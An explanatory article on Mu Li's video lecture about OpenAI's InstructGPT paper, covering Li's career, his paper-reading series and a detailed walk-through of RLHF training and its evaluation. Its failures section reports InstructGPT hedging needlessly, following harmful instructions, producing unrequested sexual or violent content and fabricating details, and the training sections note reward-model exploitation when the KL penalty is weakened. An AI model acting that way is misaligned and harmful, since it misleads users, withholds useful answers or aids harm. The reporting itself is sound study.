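# Mu Li's Bilibili lecture on OpenAI's InstructGPT paper

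## Mu Li's paper-reading series, its audience and the InstructGPT episode

Mu Li (李沐) is a machine-learning researcher who publishes Chinese-language video lectures on research papers in a series called 论文精读 ("close paper reading"). On 29 December 2022 he posted a 67-minute lecture on OpenAI's paper about InstructGPT, a group of language models that the company had trained to follow users' instructions. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT a month earlier without a research paper, and the InstructGPT paper was the closest thing available to a technical account of how such a system is built. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI presented the result as "alignment", which it used to mean getting a model to act on its user's intentions.

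### Li's career

Li earned his doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University under Alex Smola. He later co-founded the software project MXNet and worked as a senior principal scientist at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, according to 凤凰网's *大神李沐杀入世界模型* (2026). He left to start a company in 2023, so he gave the InstructGPT lecture while he was at AWS.

As a student, he researched how to train a model on many computers at once. In 2014 he and several colleagues published a design for a "parameter server". One group of machines stores the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The other machines, called workers, each hold a share of the data. Each worker fetches the current parameters, computes how they should change to fit its share better, and sends the change back. Li's design let workers continue without waiting for one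 another at every step, though they sometimes computed with slightly outdated parameters. MXNet, a library for building and training neural networks, grew out of the same research, and its maintainers have since archived the code.

Students are more likely to know Li from *Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook he wrote with three co-authors. Its Chinese edition, *动手学深度学习* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2023), reached release 2.0.0 in August 2023. The book combines explanations and mathematics with code that readers can run. According to the book's GitHub page, more than 500 universities in over 70 countries teach from the Chinese or English edition.

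Li and Smola founded Boson AI in 2023. Smola had spent seven years at AWS, and the company initially aimed to explore large language models for interaction with users, according to SCAI's short biography, *Alex SMOLA*. Boson now focuses on voice. It had raised $70 million by July 2026, Herrera reported in *How an ex-AWS scientist plans to take on OpenAI and Meta* (2026). In November 2026 Li took a second post as co-founder and chief technology officer of Aimotion, which sells AI sales and marketing tools to the car trade. He remains Boson's chief technology officer, according to both 凤凰网 and 新浪科技's *刚刚，李沐加入Aimotion！出任联创兼CTO* (2026).

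### Bilibili and the format of the series

Li posts the lectures on Bilibili, a Chinese video site popular with people in their twenties and thirties. Sixth Tone, in *Math, Space, and Home Renovations*, compared the site to YouTube and reported that around the end of 2023 it had 103 million daily users and 4.7 billion daily views, or about 46 views per user per day. Most of those views must be of short or light material, but people also watch long lectures there. Song Hao, an associate professor in Shandong, had the most viewing time of any creator on the site in 2023, and his lessons in advanced mathematics had 140 million views.

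张子豪 (Zihao Zhang), who posts as 同济子豪兄 and has about 200,000 followers, also reads classic AI papers aloud, taking viewers through them sentence by sentence, and offers Chinese versions of Stanford courses. Zhang says the purpose is to save people time and attention. That is useful for a paper like OpenAI's, which is 68 pages long and in English.

Li's series began in October 2021. The one-line description on its episode list translates roughly as "classic and new deep-learning papers, read closely, paragraph by paragraph". A lecturer works through the text of a paper in detail and explains it. Guests recorded some episodes. Li also published AutoCut, a tool for cutting video in a text editor.

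A copy of the list from the end of March 2023 survives in ecosyste.ms' *beinggod/paper-reading*. It has 49 entries between the lecture on the Transformer (27 October 2021), the network design behind nearly all current language models, and the one on GPT-4 (30 March 2023). The shortest runs three and a half minutes, and just over half run longer than an hour, so the InstructGPT episode is of ordinary length at 67 minutes. Videos came out on ten consecutive Fridays from 27 May to 29 July 2022, but there were gaps of several weeks that autumn.

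Li chose a broad range of papers. Much of the first year deals with image recognition, and other lectures cover AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Stanford's annual AI Index. Four episodes discuss a University of Chicago Press handbook on doing and writing up research. In May and June 2022, Li covered four papers on systems for training very large models across many processors (Pathways, GPipe, Megatron-LM and ZeRO), a subject close to his own field. He had discussed the parameter server paper for 97 minutes that April.

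It is unclear whether Li still lectures regularly. BestHub's *Li Mu Returns to Bilibili with a Real-Time AI Avatar*, an undated summary of someone else's article, reports that he returned after a year away to demonstrate Higgs Avatar v1, an animated face that talks with the viewer in real time. The avatar's name is consistent with Higgs RealTime, the Boson speech model Herrera reported on, but the summary is the only source for the year's absence.

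### Language models before InstructGPT

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text comes next. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token it knows, given the tokens that came before. The probability of a whole passage $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is the product of these:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

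In pretraining, developers fit the model's parameters to a very large body of text. At every position, the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce $-\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$, which gets smaller as the model gives the true next token, $x_t$, a higher probability. The next token is already in the text, so nobody has to write out correct answers, and developers can pretrain on a large part of the public web.

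OpenAI's GPT models are of this type. The first, in 2018, had 117 million parameters. GPT-2 had up to 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had up to 175 billion in 2020, about 1,500 times as many as the first. According to the Chinese slide deck *InstructGPT* (2023), the training text also grew, from about 11,000 books to a mixture of web pages, books and Wikipedia.

People use such a model by giving it a prompt, a text that the model continues. GPT-3 can translate a sentence, for example, if the prompt first gives a few other sentences with their translations. Writing prompts takes some skill, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes coaxing GPT-3 into tasks with "carefully engineered text prompts". The difficulty comes from pretraining. On the web, a question is likely to be followed by an answer, but also by more questions, as on an exam sheet. Training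 a model only to predict text does not teach it to prefer the answer, or to prefer a true answer to a common mistake. OpenAI wrote that models trained to predict the next word "aren't aligned with their users".

Fine-tuning, the usual way to change a pretrained model's behavior, means continuing to train the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3, first on answers that people had written and then, through reinforcement learning, using people's rankings of the model's own answers.

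### From OpenAI's announcement to Li's lecture

OpenAI announced the InstructGPT models on 27 January 2022 and made them the default language models in its API, the paid interface programmers use to send prompts to the company's models. The paper followed on 4 March, according to the paper-notes entry *InstructGPT*. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short reaction written soon after publication, places the paper at the end of a series from 2017, 2019 and 2021. Its author expected the paper to be "a big deal".

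InstructGPT drew wider attention only after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A blogger whose friends kept sending viral articles about ChatGPT and asking for an opinion remarked in the Chinese post *InstructGPT/ChatGPT 简读* that the work behind it was almost a year old and people had only just noticed. The blogger found the core idea fairly simple, and joked that anyone who trains a large model now has to write more than fifty pages to justify the money spent on it.

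OpenAI described ChatGPT as "a sibling model to InstructGPT" with slight differences in data collection, and the February 2023 slides repeat that phrase. The blog post overstates the similarity by treating the two models as the same. OpenAI built ChatGPT from a later model, in what it called the GPT-3.5 series, and trained it on conversations. A viewer who came to Li's lecture to find out how ChatGPT worked would have learned the method, but not the particular model or data.

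Li presents the episode himself. It appears in the series' list as "Instruct GPT", with the date 29 December 2022 and a running time of 1:07:10. Its Bilibili ID is BV1hd4y187CR and its YouTube ID is zfIGAwD1jOQ. People often misdate the video to 2023.

The lecture came out 29 days after ChatGPT and 300 days after the paper, and ChatGPT probably prompted it. The long delay after the paper is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the series often covered papers late. The table lists the series' main lectures on language models from March 2022 on.

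| Subject of the lecture | Paper | Lecture | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 2018–2020 | 3 March 2022 | 1:29:58 |
| Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code | July 2021 | 10 March 2022 | 47:58 |
| Chain of thought, prompting a model to reason in steps | January 2022 | 23 October 2022 | 33:21 |
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | 29 December 2022 | 1:07:10 |
| HELM, a broad set of tests for language models | November 2022 | 20 January 2023 | 1:23:37 |
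| Anthropic's paper on RLHF | April 2022 | 10 March 2023 | 1:01:51 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 1:20:38 |

The lectures on Codex, chain of thought and Anthropic's paper came eight, nine and eleven months after the papers. The InstructGPT paper had also just appeared in the proceedings of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which would have been a reason to read it that December even without ChatGPT. The series' later turn towards large language models is clearer evidence of ChatGPT's influence. Only one of the five videos before the InstructGPT episode is about a large language model, compared with at least three of the five after it, and the GPT-4 lecture followed that model's release by little more than two weeks. These are small numbers, and Li may have just been following the field, which was turning the same way.

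The order also prepared regular viewers well. Li had already covered the Transformer, and he had covered the three GPT papers in a lecture posted one day before OpenAI's InstructGPT paper came out. He could assume that viewers knew what pretraining was and what GPT-3 could do, and spend the hour on what OpenAI had added. Ten weeks later, those still following the series could compare OpenAI's method with Anthropic's version.

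### The size of the audience

The episode's view count is the most direct measure of its audience. The series' list shows live Bilibili and YouTube counters beside the entry but keeps no record of earlier figures. The two counters probably cover largely separate groups, since the Chinese authorities block YouTube on the mainland. Neither measures how many people watched all 67 minutes.

The GitHub repository for the whole series, essentially a list of episodes with links, had 32,800 stars in an undated copy of Li's profile. The copy is from 2023 or later, because it gives Boson AI as Li's company. A star is a bookmark that any registered user can set. The repository had over one and a half times as many stars as MXNet, the software Li helped to found, which had 20,800. The textbook's Chinese edition had 76,500. The star count is good evidence that the series reached many programmers and that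 they thought it worth returning to.

The GitHub star count is poor evidence of how many people watched this one lecture. It gives a star from 2021, when the series was mainly about other things, the same weight as one from January 2023, and people can watch Bilibili videos without a GitHub account. The count could as easily understate the InstructGPT episode's audience as overstate it. Bilibili's 103 million daily users are potential viewers, but that figure can't be used to estimate how many watched. The safest conclusion is that the series has a large technical following, an unknown share of which watched this lecture.

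It is harder to establish how those viewers received the lecture, or what Li told them beyond the content of the paper, because little of it exists in writing. One reader's notes on the InstructGPT paper, from February 2023, have a short entry for "Review by Li Mu 李沐 on Bilibili" with two remarks, one on the engineering effort that reinforcement learning requires and one on the practical use of the method. What can be attributed to Li himself is based on those remarks.

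## How InstructGPT turns human judgements into training

In the paper Li lectured on, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues train GPT-3 in three steps. First, they fine-tune it on answers written by people (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Then they train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people rank the fine-tuned model's answers. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Each PPO training run requires scores for about 256,000 new answers, which the reward model provides without anyone having to read them.

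The approach is older than InstructGPT. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having people choose between video clips one or two seconds long. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) developed it further for summaries. Ouyang and colleagues followed the procedure of these two language papers but applied it to nearly anything a customer might ask for.

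### The labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Some customers' prompts dealt with sensitive subjects, so the researchers wanted people who would notice harmful text. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. The researchers also graded candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts from 1 to 7. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The cutoffs were about 75% agreement with the researchers and a grade of 6, but the researchers applied them loosely and made the final choice by judgement. Since the test rewarded agreement with the researchers, the contractors' rankings probably leaned towards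 the researchers' taste.

The labelers worked from written instructions and could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They had to work out what the user wanted and skip prompts that were too unclear. If a user requested something harmful, the criteria of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness could conflict. The labelers put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

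### The prompts and the three datasets

Customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so OpenAI had labelers write the first prompts. Some were tasks the labelers made up, some were instructions with several worked examples, and some were based on uses that customers had described when they applied for access to the API. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on answers to these prompts and released it as a beta in early 2021. OpenAI then collected the prompts customers typed into that model in the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where it notified them that it might train on their prompts. It did not use data from customers' finished products.

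OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took at most 200 from each user, and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. It then split the data into training, validation and test sets by user ID, so that all of one user's prompts went into the same set. A user building a product is likely to send many variations of one prompt. A random split would have put some of those variations in the training set and others in the test set, making the test results look too good.

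A language classifier labeled about 96% of the data as English, though Ouyang and colleagues estimated that the true share might be 99% or more. The rest was in at least 20 other languages, including Chinese. Of the API prompts in the reward-model dataset, 45.6% asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement, 12.4% were open questions, and 11.2% asked for ideas.

The researchers made three datasets from these prompts:

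| Dataset | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Sent by API users | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The SFT figure overstates how varied the training data was, because the researchers turned a labeler's instruction with several worked examples into several prompts by changing which examples they showed. Half of the answers to labeler-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, probably because many tasks needed only a label such as "positive" or "negative". Labelers wrote 89% of the SFT prompts but only 20% of the reward model's, so customers' requests mostly entered the training after the first step.

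### Step 1: supervised fine-tuning

SFT trains the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the text is a prompt followed by a labeler's answer. After one epoch, or one pass through the dataset, the model began to overfit, meaning it kept improving on the training examples but got worse at predicting answers in the validation set. Developers would normally stop there, but Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs because the model's answers kept getting better scores from the reward model and from people.

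These results are compatible because they measure different things. The validation loss depends on how much probability the model gives to the exact words a labeler wrote. A model that grows more confident in its own phrasing does worse on this measure whenever the labeler phrased the answer differently, even if human raters would find both answers equally good. The researchers found that the reward model's scores predicted human ratings better than the validation loss did, so they used the reward model, which is trained in the second step, to choose the final SFT model from the first.

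The usual three-step diagram also omits that PPO starts from a separately fine-tuned GPT-3. The researchers trained it on the same demonstrations for only two epochs, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The paper uses the 16-epoch model as a baseline.

### Step 2: the reward model

A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, replacing the last layer, which produces probabilities for tokens, with one that has a single output. The main text gives the SFT model as the starting point, but according to an appendix, the final version started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets. The researchers got similar results either way. They also tried a reward model with 175 billion parameters, but its training was less stable and PPO would have needed much more compute. They therefore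 used the 6-billion-parameter model to score the answers of language models of every size.

InstructGPT's labelers graded each answer from 1 to 7, but the reward model learned from their rankings. Ziegler and colleagues had found that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful in tests on artificial tasks. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives more information per prompt than asking only for the best of four, as Ziegler and colleagues had done.

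A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 prompts must have produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

The pairs from one prompt overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all pairs into one large dataset, each answer came up in as many as $K-1$ separate updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single epoch. They solved this by putting all pairs from a prompt into the same batch element, so that the pairs contribute to a single update. This also takes less compute, because the model processes each answer only once. With nine answers, it reuses the nine scores for all 36 pairs.

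For one prompt $x$, the loss that Ouyang and colleagues use is an average over all its pairs:

$$\ell(x;\theta)=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)}-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

In each pair, the labeler preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. The reward model gives answer $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average loss over all prompts. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, used here as the predicted probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$.

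This way of turning scores into probabilities is called the Bradley–Terry model and dates from 1952. Christiano and colleagues compared it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. The most common type of reward model is based on Bradley–Terry, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Suppose a labeler ranks four answers A, B, C and D, from best to worst, and the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that the labeler prefers A to B is $\sigma(1.0)=0.73$, and this pair adds $-\log 0.73=0.31$ to the sum. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the pair would add 1.31. If C scores 0.7 and D scores −0.8, the model has placed C above B, contrary to the labeler's ranking, and that pair adds 0.97. The six pairs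 add up to 2.40, an average of 0.40 for the prompt, and the misordered pair accounts for about 40% of the total. Training will mainly push the scores of B and C towards the right order.

Only differences between scores affect the loss, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The researchers therefore shifted the scores so that the labelers' written answers averaged zero.

### Step 3: reinforcement learning with PPO

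The third step uses the 31,144 prompts that have no human labels. The language model gets a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the exchange ends there. A training run repeats this about 256,000 times, roughly eight per prompt.

PPO turns the scores into changes to the model. It uses four networks: the model in training, a fixed copy of the SFT model, the reward model and a value function, which estimates what score to expect. PPO makes an answer's tokens more probable if the answer scores better than expected and less probable if it scores worse. The model writes answers in batches of 512, and PPO updates its parameters eight times per batch, so the later updates use answers written by an earlier version of the model. To keep these updates reliable, PPO stops pushing a token's probability further in the same direction once it has moved more than 20% from its value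 when the model wrote the answer.

The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, has three parts:

$$\text{objective}(\phi)=E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

$\pi_\phi^{RL}$ is the language model in training, with parameters $\phi$, and $\pi^{SFT}$ is the two-epoch SFT model it started from. Each $E$ is an average, the first over customers' prompts and the answers the model writes to them, and the second over passages from GPT-3's pretraining data. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8.

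The first part, $r_\theta(x,y)$, is the reward model's score. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty lowers the reward for answers to which the model now assigns a much higher probability than the SFT model did.

Suppose two answers to the same prompt are each 50 tokens long. The first scores 1.0, and each of its tokens is 20% more probable than under the SFT model. The logarithm of the probability ratio is $50\times\log 1.2\approx 9.1$, so the penalty is $0.02\times 9.1\approx 0.18$ and the reward is 0.82. The second answer scores 1.4, but each of its tokens is twice as probable as under the SFT model. Its penalty is $0.02\times 50\times\log 2\approx 0.69$, which leaves a reward of 0.71. The penalty therefore gives the first answer the higher reward, even though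 the reward model scored it lower.

The penalty is necessary because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those the labelers ranked. Ziegler and colleagues warned that a model trained to write positive text without any such constraint would become incoherent. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested the effect of weakening the penalty. As it weakened, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, and at the weakest penalty the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues also tried different values of $\beta$ and found that 0 and 2 both gave poor human ratings, while the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02.

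Another protection is to collect new rankings as the model changes. Steps 2 and 3 can alternate, so that labelers rank the latest model's answers and the researchers train a new reward model on those rankings. The researchers only did this to a limited extent for InstructGPT, since most of the rankings were of answers from SFT models.

The third part of the objective rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text. Without it, the model got worse at several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation, a loss the researchers call an alignment tax. Strengthening the KL penalty alone was not enough to prevent this. Even at $\beta=2$, a hundred times the usual value, the reading-comprehension scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The KL penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it probably does little to preserve skills that those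 prompts seldom call for, while pretraining text covers a much wider range of skills. The researchers used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote, and this reversed most of the loss.

The paper calls models trained with $\gamma=0$ "PPO" and those trained with the full formula "PPO-ptx". The name InstructGPT refers to the PPO-ptx models. Training the largest one took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for one day). That is about twelve times as much compute as SFT took, but less than 2% of what was used to pretrain GPT-3.

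### How often the labelers agreed

All of this depends on rankings that people often disagreed about. The training labelers agreed with one another on which answer was better 72.6% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Ouyang and colleagues considered this quite high for such a complex task. Researchers on the earlier summarization paper had agreed with one another 73% of the time. A separate group of labelers, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening therefore doesn't seem to have made the labelers more consistent, although it may have made them better at spotting harmful text.

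Disagreement among labelers limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. If labelers judge independently, a model that always picked the more popular answer would match a randomly chosen labeler between 73% and 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if labelers split evenly on some pairs and all agree on the rest, and the higher one if every pair is equally contentious. In a test with the labelers divided into five groups, the reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out of training with 69.6%. So the models were probably slightly to moderately short of the best possible accuracy, and they had learned more than the habits of particular labelers.

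To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most of the comparisons. The training data therefore didn't directly show whether people would all rank a pair the same way or split evenly. The reward model could only pick up a split indirectly, from different labelers' choices on similar prompts. Some disagreement must be simple error. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, but the InstructGPT loss has no such allowance. Other disagreements are real differences of opinion, which a single score represents badly. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that people's preferences shift during labeling, depend on how a question is framed, and have several dimensions that the reward model reduces to one number.

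Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate the majority's view. If 80% of labelers prefer a polite answer to a blunt one, the reward model's loss is lowest when the polite answer scores $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.39$ higher. Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the model that best balances reward against the KL penalty, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the SFT model writes both answers equally often and $\beta=0.02$, the polite answer becomes $e^{69}$ times as probable as the blunt one, so the model would almost never be blunt, even though a fifth of the labelers preferred it. The actual effect is in the same direction but weaker, because real training stops well short of that optimum and the pretraining term also counteracts it. It still makes the choice of labelers matter more than their 73% agreement would suggest.

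## What the paper measured and what it called alignment

Pretraining teaches GPT-3 to predict the next word of a web page, but its users want it to follow their instructions "helpfully and safely". Ouyang and colleagues call the pretraining objective "misaligned" because of this gap. The word doesn't imply that GPT-3 has bad aims of its own.

The paper calls a model aligned if it acts in accordance with its user's intentions. Some intentions are explicit, such as an instruction to answer in two paragraphs. Others are implicit, since a user presumably also wants the answer to be true and not toxic or biased. In practice, the researchers adopted three criteria from a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and others. The model should help the user solve the task (helpful), not make things up or mislead (honest), and not hurt people or the environment (harmless).

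Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are not easy to measure. The labelers judged helpfulness, but they hadn't written the prompts and had to guess what the user meant. Testing honesty would require comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, which the researchers couldn't read, so they measured truthfulness instead, meaning whether the statements are correct. The version in the NeurIPS proceedings uses the word "truthful" in its evaluation criteria. For harmlessness, labelers at first marked answers as "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. The researchers replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

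The researchers prioritized helpfulness in the training data because otherwise they would have had to teach the model when to refuse harmful requests. The right threshold for refusing depends on the application, and a model might also learn to refuse innocent requests, so they left the problem for later. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because they cared most about those. Even then, a much more helpful answer could still rank higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't high-stakes, such as medical advice. The evaluation therefore penalized some behavior that the training had rewarded. This probably had little effect on the overall results, because openly harmful answers were too rare in the test to reveal significant differences between models.

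Chinese writers translate "alignment" as 对齐 (*duìqí*), an everyday word for lining things up. A bilingual copy of OpenAI's announcement uses 对齐研究 for "alignment research". The Chinese translation *InstructGPT* follows the paper in explaining 对齐 as getting a model to act on explicit and implicit intentions. It translates "not aligned with their users" as 没有对齐 but describes the misaligned objective as 有偏差, roughly "off target", so readers can't see that the English terms are related. The translation omits the results and discussion. It also cites work from 2023, so it is later than Li's lecture and isn't evidence of how Li explained the term.

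### Which answers the labelers preferred

The main test used prompts from customers whose data had not gone into training. Labelers compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which the researchers chose as a baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. The models tested had 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The paper's best-known result is that labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters.

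Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. The researchers also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, a text containing worked examples that encourages the model to follow instructions. Two of them each spent an hour looking for a good prompt, and they used the one with the highest reward-model score. InstructGPT's win rate then fell to 71%, plus or minus 4 points. Part of its advantage was therefore that customers no longer had to do this work themselves. OpenAI's announcement similarly described the training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had.

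The test prompts may have favored InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier versions of it. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

Reinforcement learning also improved on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT baseline 73.4% of the time, plus or minus 2 points, and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71% of the time. Despite these similar rates, the paper reports that SFT did better than few-shot GPT-3 when labelers compared the two.

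The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks with instructions. The resulting models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons with the SFT baseline, which had fewer than 13,000 training prompts. The type of data evidently mattered more than the amount. Tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, are especially common in academic collections but made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

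The labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This is good evidence that the model hadn't just learned the quirks of its own labelers, but weaker evidence of what people in general prefer, because OpenAI recruited both groups through the same two companies.

### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

"Closed-domain" tasks, such as summarizing an article, require the model to use only information in the prompt. On these tasks, InstructGPT made something up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is a large improvement, but a customer would still have had to check every summary.

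The evidence from TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, is less clear. The introduction to the March 2022 paper says that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. The NeurIPS version says only "more often". When models graded the answers, the largest InstructGPT scored 69% with the standard prompt and GPT-3 scored 25%. When people graded them, the gains were "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. In the acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's creators, for pointing out that the automatic grading overstated the gains. The human grading is more reliable, but readers of the Chinese translation see only the "about twice as often" claim.

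For toxicity, the researchers had the models continue passages from a dataset called RealToxicityPrompts, and an automatic tool scored the results. They deliberately included many toxic passages, so the scores are higher than they would be in normal use. These are the average scores for the largest models:

| Instruction given to the model | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
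| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when told to be respectful, and human raters found the same. When told to be offensive, it was considerably more toxic than GPT-3. The 6-billion-parameter version scored 0.512 for toxicity, about twice the score of GPT-3 at that size. These results are consistent with a model that has become better at following instructions but has not otherwise become less toxic.

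InstructGPT showed no improvement on bias. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and calculated how evenly the model divides its probability between them:

$$H=-\sum_i P_i\log_2 P_i$$

An even split gives an entropy $H$ of 1 bit, which counts as unbiased, and a 96–4 split gives about 0.24 bits. On CrowS-Pairs, one of the two datasets, GPT-3 scored 0.410 and InstructGPT 0.413. With the instruction to be respectful, GPT-3's score fell to 0.362 and InstructGPT's to 0.243, so InstructGPT appeared more biased. But a model that always chose the sentence *against* the stereotype would also score badly, which is a serious weakness of the measure. The researchers found no clear pattern in the bias and thought the instructed models simply assigned higher probability to their answers.

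### The alignment tax and the cost of training

PPO-ptx removed more of the alignment tax on some tests than on others. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Worked examples | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
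| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French-to-English translation | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

With worked examples, PPO-ptx recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on the other two tests. On DROP without examples, it recovered only about 15%. The SFT model had lost nearly as much on that test, so reinforcement learning is probably not the main cause. Some of the loss may also come from style, since the test compares the model's words with a short reference answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence would lose points. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, PPO-ptx did better than GPT-3.

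Ouyang and colleagues care about this tax because a high one would give developers a reason to use more capable but unaligned models. They also argue that alignment training costs little compared with pretraining. SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute and PPO-ptx took 60, while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. Since labelers preferred the small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, they concluded that spending on alignment would help their customers more at the time than spending on larger models. They say collecting the data was also cheap relative to pretraining, but they confirm in the NeurIPS checklist that they did not report what they paid the labelers, so outsiders can't check this.

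### Failures the researchers reported

InstructGPT sometimes answered questions as if their false premises were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories about how a sock might help the brain, then added that no hard evidence supported them. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few questions of this kind.

It also hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers thought this came partly from their instructions, which told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. The labelers may have rewarded hedging too often, and the reward model would then have learned to do the same.

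The model did worse when a prompt had several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It sometimes answered in English when the prompt was in another language. It also produced sexual and violent content that nobody had asked for. The researchers thought that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it would follow harmful instructions. This was a fairly direct result of putting helpfulness first in training.

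### "Who are we aligning to?"

In a section on whose intentions the model had learned to follow, Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not to "human values".

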